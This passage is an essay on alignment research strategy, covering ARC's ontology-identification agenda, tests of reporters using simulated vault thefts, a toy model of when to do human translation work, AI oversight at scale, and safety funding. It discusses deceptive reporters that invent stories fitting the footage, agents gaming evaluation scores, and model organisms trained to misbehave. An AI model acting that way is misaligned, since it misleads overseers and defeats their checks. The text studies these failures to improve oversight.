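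A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* wanted a programme that would test and improve the assumptions researchers make when they analyse models, without aiming for a universal theory. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of the agenda since its work on explanations began. ARC kept the larger goal, but it has found smaller problems with clear measures of success by studying random networks. Christiano puts the chance of reaching the most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete at about 10%. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6–12 months.

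AI systems can already help with problems that have clear measures of success. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models freely, partly to learn what the models could do. One entrant chose the directions and ran the experiments, but had Claude write all the code. Wu and colleagues left some well-defined mathematics for others, such as extending their proofs to more kinds of neurons and working out exactly how the error grows with depth. By late 2026, these problems looked suitable for the strongest models. Turning anomaly detection into a precise conjecture is a different kind of task, because nobody has a statement for a model to prove.

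ARC's definition of an explanation has already made some work easier to judge. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, someone posted an AI-written summary claiming that a new tool had explained the 432-parameter network from AlgZoo. An impressive summary like this is hard for an outsider to assess, but ARC could check the claim against its strict standard for explanations if it had the code. Researchers don't yet have a comparable standard for translations.

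### Thefts that the examiners know about

Even if people can't define a correct translation, they can build cases where they know the right answer. ARC's idea of having an operator stage thefts that fool the observers failed as a guaranteed way to train a reporter. It is more promising as a way to test one, because a test needs only some such thefts and an examiner who keeps the answers out of the training data.

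Researchers could do this in a computer simulation of the vault, which would record the diamond's true position whatever the cameras showed. These records would provide labels for the fourth row of the earlier table, which nobody could label in a real vault. Researchers would train a reporter on cases that observers judge correctly, then ask it about 100 thefts that no observer could notice. A human simulator would get almost all of these wrong, while a direct translator would get nearly all right if the predictor had detected the thefts.

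ARC's contest provides several kinds of bad reporter to look for. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, even when the footage looks the same. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses this state as a source of random numbers and makes up any story that fits the footage. Its answers vary a great deal but have nothing to do with the truth. ARC could show on paper that such a reporter was possible, but not how often training would produce one, which experiments with a simulated vault could help to measure.

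The tests with secret words are a simple version of this approach. If the researchers hadn't chosen the secret word themselves, they couldn't have discovered that activation oracles sometimes learn to overlook it.

One criticism is that designers will include only the kinds of tampering they can imagine. To reduce this problem, one team could invent new attacks while another tries to detect them without knowing what they are. AI systems could already help both teams by writing simulations, staging thefts and training reporters. But if agents received a score every time they changed a reporter, they might learn to pass the test without finding the truth, as agents did in the weak-to-strong experiments. So examiners would have to limit access to the scores and keep a final set of thefts that nobody had used during development.

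More importantly, a simulated theft, like a planted secret, involves only concepts that people already have. Bowkis and colleagues propose getting closer to a situation in which people lack the relevant concept by using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. The expert provides the correct answer, and the non-expert stands in for a person overseeing a more knowledgeable AI. Researchers can then measure how much a method such as debate helps the non-expert.

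The jade in the vault shows how this could test translation. The non-expert would be someone who, like the owners in 1763, doesn't know that two minerals are called jade. An AI with modern knowledge would answer questions about a plan to turn jadeite into nephrite, using only words the non-expert knows. A mineralogist would then explain the difference, and the non-expert would judge whether the AI's answers had left out something important. Unlike a planted secret word, this would test whether an assistant can warn people about a distinction they have no words for.

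Bowkis and colleagues propose these tests for future research and have no results yet. The debates about unfamiliar science come closest to such tests, but their judges chose between two statements they could understand.

For harder research questions, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing an agent on projects that finished after its model's training data ended. Researchers would give the agent the early notes and code, then compare its work with what people eventually found. More projects would qualify if they used weaker models with older training data. Bowkis and colleagues also propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would show which kinds of error get past review and which ways of organising the review catch the most. Both kinds of experiment could be run with current agents.

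Experts may also be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether, and a method that repeated their mistake would then pass a test based on their answers. The gap between an expert and a non-expert is also probably much smaller than the gap between people and a superhuman AI. A mineralogist, for example, can explain the two kinds of jade in a few minutes. If a translation method fails even on concepts like these, people have good reason not to trust it with stranger ones, but success would be much weaker evidence that it works on stranger concepts. Researchers could learn more by varying the gap, such as by testing the same method on beginners, students and specialists. If accuracy fell steeply as the gap grew, they would know not to rely on the method beyond human expertise.

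Researchers could use mathematics to test people on questions that no expert has answered. A model can produce new theorems, along with false statements that closely resemble them, and a proof-checking kernel can confirm proofs of the theorems and disproofs of the false statements, so that each statement has a reliable label. Researchers could then hide the proofs and disproofs and see whether people with AI assistants can tell which statements are true. The statements would still use concepts that mathematicians had already defined, so the test would measure how well people can check unfamiliar reasoning, not unfamiliar concepts.

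## How the dispute bears on research priorities

A researcher who spends a year hiding thefts in a simulated vault can't spend that year on debate, on making assistants more honest, or on persuading governments to slow down. A simple calculation shows that someone can reasonably doubt the deferral argument without wanting more human work on translation now, or accept it without wanting less.

### An illustrative model

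Let p be the chance that assistants help with translation in time, s the chance that human work is enough if they don't, and r the share of today's work that assistants could cheaply redo. The value of working on translation now is then

V = (1 − p)s + p(1 − r)

The first term covers the case where assistants don't help in time, so today's work is useful only if people can succeed alone. The second covers the case where assistants do help, so only the work they couldn't easily redo is still useful. All the numbers below are made up to illustrate the model.

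| p | s | r | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.31 |

In the top two rows, an optimist and a pessimist about assistants get the same answer. The pessimist expects both the assistants and people working without them to fail. In the middle two rows, assistants can redo only half of today's work, and the optimist has more reason to start now than the pessimist. Doubt about assistants raises V only if s is greater than 1 − r, as in the last two rows.

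So doubts about the assistants don't by themselves justify human work now. Someone who wants that work must also think it could succeed on its own, or that assistants wouldn't easily redo it. Christiano's estimate of about 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals is a rough guide to how low s might be. The value of r depends on the task. It is probably close to 1 for building probes, and in Anthropic's August study agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. It may be much lower for defining a correct translation, because people would struggle to tell whether an assistant had redone that work well.

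The model favours early work in one respect, because it adds a chance of avoiding disaster to a share of labour saved as if the two were equally valuable. If assistants are going to succeed in time anyway, saving them some work matters only if time is short. Giving saved labour a tenth of the weight would reduce the figure in the third row from 0.38 to about 0.07.

V also covers all of today's human work together, but one more researcher can change the outcome only slightly. The chance that someone solves translation in time is p + (1 − p)s. With p = 0.7 and s = 0.1, raising s by one percentage point adds 0.3 points to that chance, and raising p by one point adds 0.9. With p = 0.3, the gains are 0.7 and 0.9 points. An optimist (p = 0.7) should therefore prefer work that makes assistants more trustworthy, unless the same effort would raise s three times as much as p. For a pessimist (p = 0.3),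 the choice is much closer.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats p as fixed, although human work on translation might raise it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two ways of combining human and AI work. On the additive view, people do some of the research, AI does more, and only the total matters. On the multiplicative view, people direct and judge the AI's work, so they get more out of the AI when they understand the problem better. Even if assistants later redid all of today's human research, the researchers would have learned to recognise a good answer.

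One commenter on that post finds language models useful only for questions they can almost answer already. They can then notice when a reply addresses the wrong question, which matters because the models usually give several convincing wrong answers before a right one. Another commenter doubts that a shortage of people who can supervise models this way would hold research back for long. That commenter may be right about questions that experiments can settle, but the claim is harder to believe about defining a correct translation.

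Supervisors' attention will be scarce in any case. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, of which people read about 50. Given the share of transcripts that the monitors flag, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. These reviewers are looking for misbehaviour rather than bad science, but people checking research would face a similar volume of material.

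The model also leaves out the order in which work has to happen. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* distinguishes parallel research, where a thousand agents can run a thousand separate experiments, from serial research, where one central difficulty blocks the rest and nobody knows how to divide it. It gives ontology identification as an example of serial research. Assistants might be able to redo serial work, but running more of them would not make it quick. Each agent may think much faster than a person, though, so serial work would still speed up, just less than parallel work.

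Finally, V doesn't count the value of an informative failure. If an assistant couldn't warn a non-expert that there are two kinds of jade, developers would have a reason to slow down before anyone relied on it for stranger concepts. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to combine alignment theory with automated research, lists finding such obstacles among its aims. It stayed independent of the AI companies partly because "we might need to yell". Assistants can also look for evidence of danger, and Carlsmith counts such evidence among the benefits of automating alignment research even if the research never produces a solution.

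### Empirical and checkable work first

Carlsmith's plan to first automate the research that is easiest to check has some commercial support. Companies want to automate many fields in which good work is hard to recognise, so they will pay for better ways of evaluating it. He warns that this help may arrive too late, after AI systems have begun to speed up their own development. He also notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. Early human work on translation would provide some of those examples.

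A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that alignment research may be inherently harder to automate than capabilities research, and that no amount of effort would remove this risk. On this view, developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue or by the production of chips and electricity, but evaluating alignment research always depends on fallible human judgement.

Anthropic's researchers have a practical reason to start with experiments. Wen and colleagues write that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Translation also offers plenty of experiments, such as fitting probes and describing neurons, but there are few ideas about what would show that a translation is correct in the cases that matter. More experiments could even make this shortage of ideas harder to see. According to *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, interpretability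 researchers got impressive results by explaining 40–60% of some behaviour, when what mattered may have been in the last 1%. This can happen without anyone cheating, so honest assistants could repeat it on a larger scale.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls handing the hard parts of alignment to automated researchers "a very good plan". It argues that people should still work on those parts now, partly because of the familiar worries about circularity and lack of time. It adds that automation will be gradual, so people will probably still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arise. It also argues that people who have never worked on those problems won't know what they are building the automated researcher for and can't give it useful feedback.

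The point about feedback applies especially well to ontology identification, but most of the work the essay recommends is experimental. Researchers would build *model organisms*, which are models trained to misbehave in known ways, and use them to learn when training goes wrong. Model organisms have the same limit as planted secrets. Researchers would also use interpretability to catch problems that behaviour doesn't reveal, and train models to report truthfully what they know and intend, which is very close to ELK.

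### Scalable oversight first

The commenter who doubted the need for supervisors instead proposed prioritising ways of overseeing AI, such as debate, formal verification and monitoring. The commenter expected this work to do more for a researcher's favourite problem than studying the problem directly, because the main obstacle would be that developers couldn't safely use their strongest models. Better oversight would also help everyone else's research. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a small increase in p was worth more than the same increase in s.

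One commenter objected that nobody can measure the chance that a given model causes a catastrophe, so talk of using stronger models at the same level of risk means little. The commenter suggested asking whether the safety team is equally worried by both plans. This can work for dangers the team can recognise, but a good human simulator wouldn't worry anyone.

Even on this view, some conceptual work is worth doing now. The same discussion lists three kinds of problem to work on before AI takes over most research. The first is problems that prevent the safe use of AI, which means oversight. The second is problems that AI will do little to speed up, such as very conceptual work and policy. The third is problems that a few years of effort could turn into something AI can speed up, with ARC's theory as the example. Defining a correct translation currently belongs to the second group. If someone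 found a definition precise enough for an assistant to prove things about, the problem would move to the third. Looking for such a definition may be the best use of a theorist's next few years.

Bowkis and colleagues also want better oversight, and suggest having an agent regularly condense a large body of research into a few new papers. Its score would depend on how well a second agent could predict the conclusions of the original research from those papers alone. People would then have far less to read and check, and could more easily work out which results depend on the same assumptions. However, the first agent would score well for preserving the original conclusions whether or not they were true, so a mistaken idea of correct translation that ran through all the original research would easily carry over into the new papers.

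### A theory of concepts first

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) included ontology identification in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They accepted that early smarter-than-human systems could do much of the later design work if people could trust the results. They concluded that people should concentrate on research they couldn't safely delegate. Their clearest example was corrigibility, since it would make little sense to have an agent with reasons to deceive people design agents without such reasons.

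On ontology identification, they argued that it is risky to delegate an important task before understanding exactly what the task is. This argument doesn't depend on deception. For example, people who know Bayes' rule can ask a machine for better approximations to it. Before anyone understood Bayesian reasoning, people could only have asked for "good ways to update probabilities", and would have had trouble judging the answers.

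Chess is another example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches every possible continuation. No computer can complete that search, but programmers have since known what their shortcuts should approximate. Nobody has yet described the ideal translation in this way, so people can't tell how close a practical method comes to it.

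This is a good argument that assistants wouldn't easily redo the work of stating the problem. It gives much less reason to think that people will succeed, and twelve years later they still haven't. Soares and Fallenstein answered the worry that their work might prove irrelevant by pointing out that all advance work carries this risk. That is true, but it doesn't help in choosing between kinds of advance work. Their other criteria help more. They preferred problems that few people were studying and that ordinary AI research might not solve. Ordinary research has since given language models many human concepts, so those criteria now favour asking what makes a translation correct over looking for one more familiar concept inside a network.

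Resolution's founders would pursue theory with AI help. They expect theory to make automation more useful, because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Researchers could use both proofs and experiments to filter out false progress, and so could safely run more automated research in parallel. But the founders also think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They aren't confident automation will work in time. David Africa argues in notes on automated research that if AI makes theorists much more productive but still can't reliably find the right abstraction, money spent on the right mathematicians will go much further than before.

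### Slowing development

More time would help with all of these, though a slowdown would be difficult to get. If a slowdown raised p from 0.3 to 0.5 and s from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance that someone solves translation in time would rise from 37% to 60%, a larger change than any single researcher could hope to make in the laboratory.

Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist and one of the researchers behind prover-estimator debate, expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. According to Tom Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Irving thinks governments should have slowed the race some time ago and should do so now. Irving complained that the heads of the AI companies are interested only in steps they would not have to take alone.

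People can support a pause and still want to leave translation to assistants. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* observes that most advocates of a pause admit it couldn't last indefinitely, so they seem to assume that research will go faster later. For some of them, a pause is a way of making premise 5 true. Carlsmith also supports restraint, but thinks it unwise to count on a long global pause.

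Pistillo and colleagues make a more modest proposal, that governments require companies to report how much of the reviewing and decision-making in AI research they have handed to agents. Companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 agents will become able to develop their successors without people, and they currently disclose their progress only when and how they choose. Such reports could show whether people were still in a position to ask how far a model's concepts had drifted from human ones, though they wouldn't measure the drift itself.

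### What funders and laboratories backed

Funding for AI safety grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives estimates for the main donors:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
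| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

Many of these figures are guesses from public information, and some money may appear twice. The 2026 estimate for Longview is double the total for the first half of the year. The table also covers AI safety as a whole, including policy. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts the technical team's grants at more than $150 million in 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) counted only about $12 million of the 2024 grants from Coefficient Giving (previously called Open Philanthropy) as technical alignment and oversight. That count probably used a narrower definition, but the definition is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

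The largest commitment to theory went to Resolution. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, and its areas of interest include debate, learning theory and ARC-style work on the knowledge contained in models. Ontology identification isn't listed by name, but the ARC-style work overlaps with it.

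Other programmes are smaller. Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, runs on a $36 million grant, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). UK AISI awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects through *The Alignment Project*, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The government expected a second round, but AISI now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models with public weights, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

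Laboratories also choose what their agents work on, which may soon matter more than grants. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agents' work for each day of human work. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* expects laboratories to direct most AI research labour when it first becomes possible to automate alignment research, and to favour problems whose value their staff can easily see. A researcher who turned part of ontology identification into a clear test might therefore attract far more work than any grant could pay for, but only on what the test measures.

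Much of the philanthropic money depends on how well the same companies do. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading laboratories lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One respondent, who would have guessed higher, reported that Claude put the chance at 10%. Another thought the loss of funding might not matter much, since money would be worth much less to safety after such a crash. The loss could matter a good deal for slow theoretical work, because a crash might give researchers more time but leave them without the money to use it.

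For now, people may be scarcer than money. Resolution says that one of the main limits on spending is the shortage of experienced researchers who can found teams, and acknowledges that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to recruit people who still need much mentoring. If translation needs people who can judge what assistants produce, someone else will have to train them.
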